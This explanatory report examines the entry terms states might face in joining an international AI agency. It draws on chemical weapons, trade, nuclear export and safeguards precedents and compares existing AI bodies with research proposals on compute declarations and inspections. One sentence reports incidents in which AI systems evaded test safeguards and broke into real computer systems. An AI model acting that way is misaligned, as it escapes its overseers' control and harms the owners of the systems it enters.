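# Conditions for States Joining an International AI Agency

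## What does it mean to set conditions for joining an international body?

An accession condition is something a state must do, or promise to do, in order to join an existing treaty or international organisation. A state must meet some conditions before it joins. For example, a country applying to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of international trade, changes its customs and tax laws while it is still an applicant. Other conditions apply after a state joins. A new party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans those weapons, has thirty days to report any it holds.

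Researchers have proposed international bodies for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and any such body would need a rule about who may join and on what terms. No agency with powers over frontier AI existed as of December 2026, so the evidence on entry terms comes mostly from trade, arms control, nuclear exports and European Union enlargement. This evidence applies only partly to AI. For example, limiting AI chips, unlike destroying nerve agent, means giving up something a state's hospitals and banks may want.

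### How a state becomes bound

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature and then ratification. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains the difference. A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification gains the right to ratify it and must immediately refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It consents to the treaty's obligations only when it ratifies. To ratify a treaty among many states, each government normally deposits a formal document with the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. The interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires.

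States can take decades to ratify a treaty after signing it. Afghanistan signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in September 2003, according to the Arms Control Association. Israel signed one day before Afghanistan and has still not ratified.

In treaty law, accession allows a state that never signed a treaty to join it in a single step, with the same legal effect as ratification. Angola joined the Chemical Weapons Convention this way in 2015. The word is also used more broadly, often when a treaty creates an organisation, to mean that a state that was not a founder becomes a member.

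A state can accede to a treaty only if the treaty provides for accession or all the parties later agree to it, so the states that negotiate the original text decide whether latecomers can enter. They usually settle this in the final clauses, the closing articles that cover matters such as signature and entry into force. They can restrict which states may join, but the United Nations handbook on final clauses notes that negotiators who want universal participation often open a treaty to "all States", a formula common in disarmament, human rights and environmental treaties.

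Founders can also set different entry conditions for themselves and for later applicants. The WTO's founding agreement, reprinted in WTO (2021), does this. Under Article XI, the parties to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, became original members by accepting the new agreements and annexing their own schedules of trade commitments. Under Article XII, any later applicant joins "on terms to be agreed". The founders also took on obligations, but they had helped to draft the general rules, and Article XII does not limit what existing members may ask of an applicant.

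An AI agency could easily end up with the same split. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify states for their oversight of AI developers, and suggests that starting with a small set of actors may be necessary to reach agreement soon. A small founding group would then write the terms for about 180 other governments. The paper also proposes board seats for states without frontier developers, but this would reduce the problem only if those states join before the founders have fixed the terms.

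### Three routes to membership

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an example of open accession. Its one-sentence accession clause, *Article XX* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), allows a state that did not sign before the convention took effect to accede at any time afterwards. There is no application to examine, and existing members have no vote on another state's accession. The Trench's *Becoming the largest weapon control treaty* (2015) contrasts this with an invitation-only club.

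*Article III* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out, sets duties that a state must meet once it joins. Within thirty days of the convention taking effect for it, the state must declare whether it has chemical weapons and, if so, give their precise location, total quantity and a detailed inventory. Within the same period, it must declare any production facility it has had since the start of 1946 and submit a general plan for destroying its weapons and plants.

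Open entry has brought nearly every state into the OPCW. Its *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) lists 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention and four states outside it: Israel, which has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which have done neither. The drawback is that a state can be a party for years before anyone knows whether its declaration was complete. Syria joined in 2013. An Associated Press story in Hiru News, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, reports that in July 2026 the OPCW restored the voting rights Syria had lost, and its executive council approved plans to destroy part of a stockpile that Syria had only recently declared.

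In negotiated accession, the applicant and existing members agree on terms, and the members review the applicant's laws, before it joins. The WTO works this way, and all existing members must agree on the terms, according to *WTO accession of new Members* by DFAT, Australia's foreign and trade ministry. The process can be long. Ethiopia's began in 2003, and by November 2026 the review had covered more than 460 legal instruments, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Advances WTO Accession Negotiations At Eighth Working Party Meeting in Geneva* (2026). The WTO (2026) reported after the same meeting that Ethiopia had signed 11 of the 17 market-access deals it was negotiating with individual members, and that members still wanted further legislative work.

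Ethiopia's trade minister presented these demands as a benefit as well as a burden. She told the meeting that membership would be a "legally binding anchor for our reforms", one that guards against a later government reversing them. Some applicants, then, want to bind themselves to reform, so they value a demanding entry process rather than seeking the easiest terms.

The existing members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group decide who may join. The group consists of 48 governments that coordinate their rules on exporting nuclear material and equipment, so that a buyer refused by one supplier cannot turn to another. Seven suppliers began meeting in 1975, after India used a Canadian-supplied reactor and American heavy water to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test. No treaty underlies the group, and its guidelines are not legally binding, according to its *NSG FAQ*. Since 1993, a government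 has needed the consensus of existing members to join and has had to accept the guidelines in full, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Members also consider whether the applicant can supply the listed goods and whether it enforces a legally based export-control system, two of the factors in The Hans India's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2015).

The WTO and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both admit members by consensus, but their members decide different things. WTO members negotiate terms with each applicant, and an applicant willing to concede more can usually advance the talks. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are the same for everyone, and its participating governments decide whether to admit a particular government. Meeting the guidelines may not be enough. India undertook in 2008 to follow them, and the group has since been unable to agree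 on admitting it. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, reports two of the objections: that India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that a larger group would find it harder to reach consensus.

A government can also follow a group's rules without joining it. Any state may adhere to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines by sending a letter to the head of the IAEA, and many non-members apply them in their national export controls. This option could matter for AI because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have Taiwan declare itself bound and accept inspections without becoming a party.

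### What a state must do, when, and who decides that it has done it

How strict a regime is depends on at least three separate things: what the body demands, when the state must deliver it, and who judges whether it has been delivered. The bodies just described differ greatly on these.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to give up a whole class of weapon and account for production going back to 1946, but a state does not have to meet any conditions or be assessed before it joins. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is nearly the reverse. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and Reitmann points out that the group does not verify whether participating governments apply them accurately. It scrutinizes states only before they join, when any existing member can veto them. A state could therefore find the suppliers' group much harder to join than the convention, but membership much less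 demanding.

The timing of conditions affects who has leverage. Before a state joins, existing members can withhold membership until it meets their conditions. Afterwards, they must rely on inspection, pressure or suspending rights, as the OPCW did with Syria's vote. This is the case for early deadlines. However, a state that has not joined owes the organisation no reports and need not admit its inspectors. If an AI agency insisted on verifying a country's chips before admitting it, the agency would need the country's permission and would have none of the powers that membership would give it. A long queue of candidates would also leave the agency knowing little about many countries.

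An agency could also take a middle course, either admitting a state at once and giving it a fixed period to comply, or admitting it with limited rights until it does. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for the hardest part of their scheme, where writing enforcement provisions into national law would become a condition of certification only "after some lead time".

A candidate can vouch for its own compliance with the conditions, as states do when they first declare their chemical weapons. Alternatively, a technical secretariat can check it, or the existing members can vote. The choice of judge affects what a condition means in practice. If the condition is "has an adequate AI law", technical staff can assess the law against a checklist, while rival governments may have reasons for delay that have little to do with the law.

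### What an AI agency might demand

Proposals for AI draw on four kinds of condition. The mildest requires a state to report the AI chips on its territory, including where they are and perhaps what they are used for (a compute declaration), and to let outsiders check the report. A state might also have to pass national law, such as a licensing system for developers. It might have to meet safety standards by making sure that the companies under its jurisdiction test and control their models to an agreed level. Or it might have to renounce some kind of development, as in the draft treaty on superintelligence, whose parties would ban AI training above set thresholds.

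These conditions depend on each other. Private companies own much of the relevant hardware, so a government that promises an accurate declaration will probably need a law that obliges those companies to report to it. A promise to renounce large training runs means little unless somebody can count the chips. Some conditions also require a state to give up more than others. A declaration only reveals information, so a state might accept that condition for years before it would consider renouncing the technology itself.

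Most proposals count AI chips and the computation they perform in training a model, both usually called "compute". The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing resources, which had roughly doubled every six months over the decade before the brief. The chips sit in large data centres that are hard to hide. They can be counted and, because they are physical, withheld from a buyer, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so a control system needs the cooperation of relatively few players. The alternative would be to inspect the models themselves, but the board judges current techniques inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to another party.

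An agreement built on compute needs a threshold, the quantity above which a violation becomes possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes two ways to state it. One is total computation, in FLOP: a FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic on a number with a decimal point. The other is processing speed, in FLOP per second. The two are linked by time:

total FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds of running

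A cluster of chips that sustains 10²⁰ FLOP per second reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in a million seconds, or about twelve days. A cluster half as fast takes about twenty-three days. Inspectors can estimate a site's speed by identifying and counting its chips, but to enforce a cap on total FLOP they must also learn how long the chips were used for one model, which is much more intrusive.

Compute is still an imperfect proxy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a developer can rent data-centre capacity in another country. Even a perfect declaration by the developer's home government would then miss the training run. The agreement must also name the chips it tracks. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialised AI accelerators and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used in violations.

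### Strict terms and the states outside

As the rented data centre shows, an agency needs both the states that host the chips and the states whose companies use them. Each additional demand gives one of them another reason not to join. Strict terms may secure better behaviour from members, but they may also keep out the states whose behaviour matters most.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has for decades had reasons both to widen its membership and to restrict it. *India's Participation in the NSG*, a paper from the Observer Research Foundation in India, cites Tadeusz Strulak, who chaired the group in 1992, for the view that wider participation gives better control over nuclear exports. But the group takes every decision by consensus, so one unsuitable member could block any of them. This has given the group reason to admit only governments that share its position on proliferation.

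The number of members is a poor guide to how well a body has resolved the tension. Some treaties instead depend on members' share of the relevant activity. The United Nations handbook cites the International Copper Study Group, whose founding terms were to take definitive effect only when states with at least 80 percent of the copper trade had accepted them. A similar rule would make sense for an AI agency because AI chips are so concentrated. An agency whose 150 members held few chips would have almost nothing to inspect, and a single large holdout, a state that stays outside although the regime needs it to join, could undo the other members' work.

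Making entry easy may not be enough to bring reluctant states into an AI agency. The Chemical Weapons Convention is about as easy to join as a treaty can be, yet four states remain outside it. No existing member is blocking Egypt or North Korea. They are deterred by the duties of membership or by their own politics and security, which a simpler admission procedure would not change. To bring in a reluctant power, an AI agency might have to change what it requires of members, a much larger concession than changing when they must meet its requirements.

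## What entry terms do existing AI bodies and published proposals set?

Governments have created several international bodies for AI since 2020, and a state can join most of them without changing how anyone on its territory develops AI. Demanding conditions, such as a ban on large training runs, appear only in researchers' proposals.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2026 and hosts it in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement there on 16 July, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to the Xinhua report *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Several of them signed through their ambassadors in Beijing, according to National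 Business Daily's *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, so states could sign after the 16 July ceremony and still be founders.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify it (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*), which left two more ratifications needed at that point.

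According to Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, Article 10 of the agreement opens membership to all states and lists no criteria, but the Council, where member states make decisions, must approve each application. Members pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the UN's Universal Postal Union and can leave with a year's notice. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching suppliers of AI with buyers, helping states build expertise, and coordinating technical standards.

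Without entry criteria, applying is simple because the applicant has no laws to pass or chips to declare, but a rejected applicant has no standard to appeal to. If the Council cannot reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. One hostile member therefore cannot keep an applicant out indefinitely, as it could in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

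A fairly small group could end up deciding. If all 29 original signatories were members, 20 would make a quorum and 14 votes would carry a decision. With only three members, two would make a quorum and both would have to agree. (Magliveras gives 13 votes and one vote, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3 and two-thirds of two is 1.3. His lower figures would be enough only if a member abstained and the Council did not count abstentions as votes.)

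The agreement leaves the Council to adopt financial regulations and set the scale of dues, and Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to fill other gaps. The first three states to ratify could settle much of this before the other signatories have a vote. A signatory that waits for its parliament might then join on terms that China and two other states chose.

A state that stays out of WAICO loses little. The agreement creates a Council and a Secretariat but no inspection body. If Magliveras is right about the clause on revenue from cooperative projects, the Council could also sell services to non-members. He expects that some governments will never want to join, particularly those in the European Union, which already has its own AI law.

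### Bodies whose members choose

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, is much more restrictive about who can join its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. When the convention opened for signature in September 2024, the Council's members could sign, as could the European Union and eleven other states that had helped to draft the text, including the United States, Japan and Argentina. Any other state needs an invitation to join.

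Article 31 of the convention sets out how a state gets an invitation to join, and Council of Europe (2025) describes the steps. The state's foreign minister normally writes to the Council of Europe's Secretary General. The secretariat consults all member states, including those outside the convention, and a committee of government legal experts examines the request. Every party to the convention must then consent before the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's governing body, can issue the invitation. The state has five years to accept, and once it joins it must help pay for monitoring the convention.

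No state can go through this procedure until the convention is in force, which requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members. Magliveras writes that nobody has ratified it, but Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that the European Union did so on 15 May 2026. As of June, the EU was the only one of 20 signatories to have ratified, so the convention was not in force and India, Brazil and Kenya, which did not help to draft it, could not yet be invited to join.

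Once the convention is in force, each new party will be able to veto later applicants. If Ukraine ratifies, for example, it could block Russia from joining. The founders evidently wanted a group that agreed on human rights and democracy, and requiring unanimous consent for new members should keep it that way. The same requirement would work poorly for a body that needed rival powers as members.

A state may need the approval of every existing party to join the convention, but it can then largely decide what membership will mean for its AI developers. Each party must address the risks created by private companies, which build most frontier AI, but it can choose how. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to these companies. Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures", and the European Union will rely on its AI Act.

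The Global Partnership on AI has published a list of entry conditions. Fifteen founding members launched this forum for research and policy advice in 2020, and in 2024 it merged its work with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. It now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. China and Russia are not among them. A candidate must:

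- adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, a set of non-binding principles
- show that it plays an active part in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad
- show that it can nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute

A joining state must also pay €20,000 a year. The OECD secretariat first reviews the candidate's expression of interest, and the existing members then consider the application form and decide by consensus. The candidate may attend meetings while the members consider its application.

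Anyone can check whether a government has adhered to the recommendation, but the condition about responsible AI requires a political judgment. Saudi Arabia's membership suggests that other members have not read "grounded in human rights" very strictly. Countries must "meet and sustain" the conditions, so in principle they also apply after entry, but the partnership has little to withhold from a member that stops meeting them, because it mainly offers a place in discussions and a vote on policy papers.

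Pax Silica is a group that the US State Department announced in December 2025 to build AI supply chains among countries the United States trusts, in competition with China. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, from spring 2026, counts eleven signatory states and explains what each brings. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has critical minerals, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar have energy and capital. Others named are India, Israel, Singapore, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The Atlantic Council expects any new member to fill a gap in the supply chain.

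The implicit entry condition here is having something the group needs. Signatories receive "concierge" help with buying American AI products, and at least three have committed money from their sovereign wealth funds. But the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, has declined repeated American invitations to sign. It takes part as a partner instead, as does Taiwan. A state that controls a scarce input can apparently get much of what it wants from such a group without joining.

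The United States had earlier sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips under its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in the second tier and objected to being kept at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration withdrew from the framework, and all three countries have since joined Pax Silica. An agency that grades states by trustworthiness could likewise offend governments whose help it needs by giving them a middling grade.

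None of these bodies bars its members from joining another, and some governments have joined or signed up to more than one. Brazil and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership and have signed the WAICO agreement. Georgia has signed both that agreement and the Council of Europe convention. Such overlap is easy while membership imposes few burdens. It would become much harder if one body required its members to restrict trade with states outside it, as some of the proposals below would.

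### The September 2026 call for an institution

In September 2026 a group of governments asked for something stronger in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 signatories were leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including two from Finland, and the President of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gave the number of countries as 20. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21. The list was open to further endorsements, so the number may have changed overnight.

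The call was partly a response to recent incidents in which AI systems evaded test safeguards and broke into real computer systems. It asks companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

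This wording commits the signatories to very little. Stanciuc says the proposed body would "verify compliance", but an institution could enable verification merely by publishing methods that states use to check one another. The call also does not say who could join or what a member would have to accept, which presumably made agreement easier. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa endorsed the call and have also signed the WAICO agreement, and they might not have done both if either had required inspections.

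The states that matter most for frontier AI (the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India) had not signed when Stanciuc wrote. The British prime minister had said that week, however, that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's G20 presidency.

American objections go beyond the wording of this call. Two days after the call was published, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same article mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The US government will evidently bargain with its main rival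 over a specific danger but opposes a general institution, even one that is easy to join.

Only six governments signed the declaration that France hosted in Paris in November, five of which had also endorsed the September call, but ten companies signed as well. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

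Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) describes the declaration as a diplomatic statement, and its effect depends on national rules. Companies have nothing to comply with in countries that have set no standards. But the declaration secured promises from leading American developers without their government's signature. An agency that admitted only states could not do this, although a state can pass laws to enforce its promises, while a company can decide to abandon them.

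### What researchers would ask of members

Researchers' proposals go further than any of these bodies, both in what members must do and in what outsiders would lose.

Trager and colleagues propose a certification scheme that uses trade to put pressure on states outside it. Certified states could refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling those states specialised chips. They suggest that certification could require states to adopt both restrictions.

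The import ban becomes more powerful as the group grows:

annual trade at risk = exports of AI-dependent goods × share bought by certified states

Suppose an uncertified country exports $10 billion of such goods a year and would have to spend $5 billion a year to meet the standards. If certified states buy 30% of these exports, a ban puts $3 billion at risk, and staying out is cheaper. If more of its customers become certified and the share reaches 70%, the country could lose $7 billion and has good reason to comply. The founders therefore need to include large markets, or the ban will threaten too little trade to persuade other countries to join.

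Making the restrictions compulsory addresses each certified state's incentive to keep trading with everyone while the others bear the cost of enforcement. But it also makes joining more expensive. If China were uncertified, a country that sells minerals to the United States and buys most of its electronics from China would have to give up a large part of its trade to join. The ban might also become harder to apply as AI spreads. When most firms use AI to design products or write software, "goods whose supply chains involve AI" could describe nearly everything a country exports, and members might hesitate to ban that much trade.

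Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) also offers states a reward for joining. Its name refers to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would lead a coalition whose members commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, and preventing non-members from undermining the first two commitments. Much of the coalition's leverage would come from control over AI chips, because the United States and its allies dominate chip production.

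The offer would appeal most to states with no frontier developers, since they would have little to regulate and much to gain from shared technology. States with leading AI companies would have more to regulate and less to gain, so the coalition could fill up with members that were never going to build a dangerous model. The offer would also compete with Pax Silica, which selects signatories for their place in the supply chain and already helps them buy American AI products. A government that can get chips that way has less reason to accept safety regulation in exchange for them.

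Other proposals rely on limits to AI development itself. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) that parties ban the development of any system that needs more computation than an agreed amount. Parties would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and, having already accepted the ban, begin negotiating an agency to enforce it. This could produce a treaty quickly, but a government that distrusts its rivals may refuse to stop its own companies before it knows how anyone will inspect the others.

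Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed proposals like these in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and proposed a milder "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers could cross the compute threshold, but only under close oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and internal governance, and an international network of government AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. A state with ambitious AI companies would find this easier to accept than a flat ban, since its companies could continue if they passed the audits. However, the state would have to let a network that includes foreign institutes halt a project in which its companies might have invested billions of dollars.

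The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has proposed the strictest terms. Its agreement would halt large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence, and would track AI chips to verify the halt. MIRI has published one version, open to all states, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A second version, in a November 2025 paper on preventing the premature creation of superintelligence, would put a coalition led by the United States and China in charge.

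A treaty open to all states could gather members without the United States or China, but its ban on frontier training would then mostly bind countries that do none. A coalition built around those two countries would cover the leading developers from the start. However, it could not begin without both of them, and in September 2026 the United States was arguing against global governance of AI. Smaller members would also have less say than those two over what counted as a violation.

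States that stay out could face consequences far worse than lost trade. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments should be prepared to destroy a data centre by force if a state insists on running it outside international control. They believe that superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, and that no state can therefore have a right to stay out. A government that doubts this premise will see the policy as a threat of war against a country that has broken no promise. Such a threat seems very unlikely to bring a nuclear-armed state into the agreement.

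### The terms compared

| Body or proposal | What a state must do | When | Who judges | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Apply and pay dues; founders sign and ratify | Approval before entry, dues afterwards | Council, by consensus or a two-thirds vote | Small: no vote, less access to cooperation projects |
| Council of Europe convention | Win an invitation, then apply the convention | Invitation before entry, duties afterwards | All parties, unanimously | Small: no part in the convention's work |
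| Global Partnership on AI | Adhere to OECD principles, show active work on responsible AI, supply experts, pay €20,000 a year | Before entry, then continuously | Existing members, by consensus | Small: no vote on its work |
| Pax Silica | Bring something useful to the AI supply chain | Before entry | In practice, mainly the United States | Less help with buying American AI products |
| Trager and colleagues | Oversee developers to an international standard; possibly restrict trade with uncertified states | Before certification, with lead time for some laws | The proposed organisation | Lost export markets and chip supplies |
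| O'Keefe | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits, help control its spread | As duties of membership | The coalition | Restricted access to chips |
| Miotti and Wasil | Ban development above a compute cap | On becoming a party | An agency to be negotiated later | None from the cap itself, which binds only parties |
| Scholefield, Martin and Barten | Submit large projects to audits and possible pauses | While projects are under way | A network of AI safety institutes | None from the audits themselves, which bind only parties |
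| MIRI | Halt large training runs and dangerous research; allow chip tracking | On becoming a party | In the paper, a coalition led by the United States and China | Pressure from members; for the book's authors, force as a last resort |

Most of the proposals describe members' duties in much more detail than how a state joins later. An applicant would want to know whether it could buy chips while its application was pending and whether a commercial rival could vote against it. If it already had a model above the threshold, it would need to know whether to delete the model, stop using it or just train nothing larger. Members would want to know what happens if a newcomer's first declaration is false.

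These gaps matter more in the proposals than in the existing bodies. A country that waits ten years for a seat in the Global Partnership on AI loses little. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, a country with adequate oversight could lose its chip supply and export markets while it waited for certification, and the states already certified might profit from the delay.

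## Should a state have to declare its computing power and accept inspections to join?

Nuclear inspection is the closest precedent for a compute declaration. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every party except the five recognised nuclear powers must report its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let inspectors check the report. These duties come from the treaty, and a state can belong to the IAEA without accepting them, as India, Israel and Pakistan do. A state can join the NPT without being inspected first. It then has a fixed period to open its nuclear programme to inspectors, and some states have missed the deadline by decades.

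### From accession to the first inspection

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT commits never to acquire them. It must also negotiate a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which places all its nuclear material under inspection. Article III, in the *Text of the Treaty* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), requires latecomers to start negotiations no later than the day they deposit their instrument of ratification or accession. The agreement must take effect within eighteen months of the start of negotiations.

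Most of the content comes from a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state accepts safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful nuclear activities. It sends the IAEA an initial report of this material within thirty days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Inspectors then check that the report is correct, meaning the listed material is there in the stated amounts, and complete, meaning the state has left nothing out.

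Checking correctness is largely a matter of bookkeeping and measurement:

expected stock = opening stock + production and receipts − shipments and losses

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, inspectors should find 550 kg. They weigh and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to learn whether anyone has moved it between visits. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Checking that a declaration is complete is harder, because inspectors have to look for things that nobody has listed.

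The deadlines have had little force. In June 2025 three NPT parties still had no comprehensive agreement in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists them as Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia, alongside South Sudan, which has not joined the NPT. Somalia had been a party since 1970, but its agreement and Guinea's came into force only in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (EEAS, 2026). The treaty sets no penalty for lateness, and other governments had little reason to press three countries with no significant nuclear industry.

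Many states with little or no nuclear material have a small quantities protocol, an addition to the safeguards agreement that suspends most of the agreement's procedures. The original version suspended the initial report and the IAEA's right to verify, so inspectors could not check whether a state qualified for the exemption. In 2005 the IAEA's governing board judged this a weakness and approved a revised text that restores both. By June 2025, 86 states had the revised version and 13 still had the original. The IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about those 13.

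An AI agency could reasonably spare countries with few chips routine inspections. It should still require the initial report and keep the right to visit, because a country with nothing to declare can acquire a large data centre within a year or two.

### Two first declarations

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 because it wanted power reactors from the Soviet Union, which insisted on membership. Its eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement ran out in 1987. The IAEA had sent it the wrong kind of model agreement, so it received another eighteen months, but it missed that deadline too. It refused to sign while American nuclear weapons remained in South Korea. The United States withdrew them in 1991, and North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. North Korea had then been a party to the treaty for more than six years, but inspectors had had no right to see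 the plutonium-producing reactor it started at Yongbyon in 1986.

In its initial report in May 1992, North Korea declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium and said it had extracted this from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant to check this. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates when the plutonium was last purified. The samples pointed to several operations over a number of years, and the waste did not match the plutonium North Korea had presented. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, but could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

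American satellite images suggested that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste at two undeclared sites. The IAEA demanded access in February 1993. North Korea replied that the sites were military, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it again announced that it was leaving, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The IAEA has had no access to the country since 2009, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

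South Africa had a larger secret and handled it very differently. It had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty in July 1991. Its safeguards agreement took effect that September, more than a year ahead of the deadline, and it filed its initial report in October. The report listed highly enriched uranium without disclosing that the material had come from bombs. A safeguards agreement covers the material a state has now, so South Africa did not have to explain how it had used the uranium in the past.

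The inspectors still had to establish that the list was complete. They worked through years of daily operating records from the pilot plant that had enriched the uranium, and compared what went in with what came out:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

A shortfall in South Africa's declared stock could mean hidden bomb material, and the first calculations did show an apparent discrepancy. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the weapons, and the IAEA added weapons specialists to its team. They interviewed staff, visited the former weapons buildings and examined the shafts South Africa had dug for a nuclear test. By September 1993 the IAEA had found the declared stock consistent with what the plant could have made, within the uncertainty of the data. South Africa had destroyed many weapons documents, but it had kept the production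 records and let inspectors go where they asked.

North Korea and South Africa both filed their reports without fully disclosing their past nuclear work, and neither faced a test at entry that would have told them apart. Inspections told them apart within about two years, relying on physical traces in North Korea and on old records and a cooperative government in South Africa. An AI agency would have much less physical evidence, because a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has not.

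### Access to places nobody has declared

In 1991 IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. Routine inspections concentrated on declared material, so a government could follow the rules in its declared buildings and do secret work in others nearby. After what happened in Iraq and North Korea, the agency's members concluded that inspectors needed more authority, and in 1997 its board approved the model Additional Protocol.

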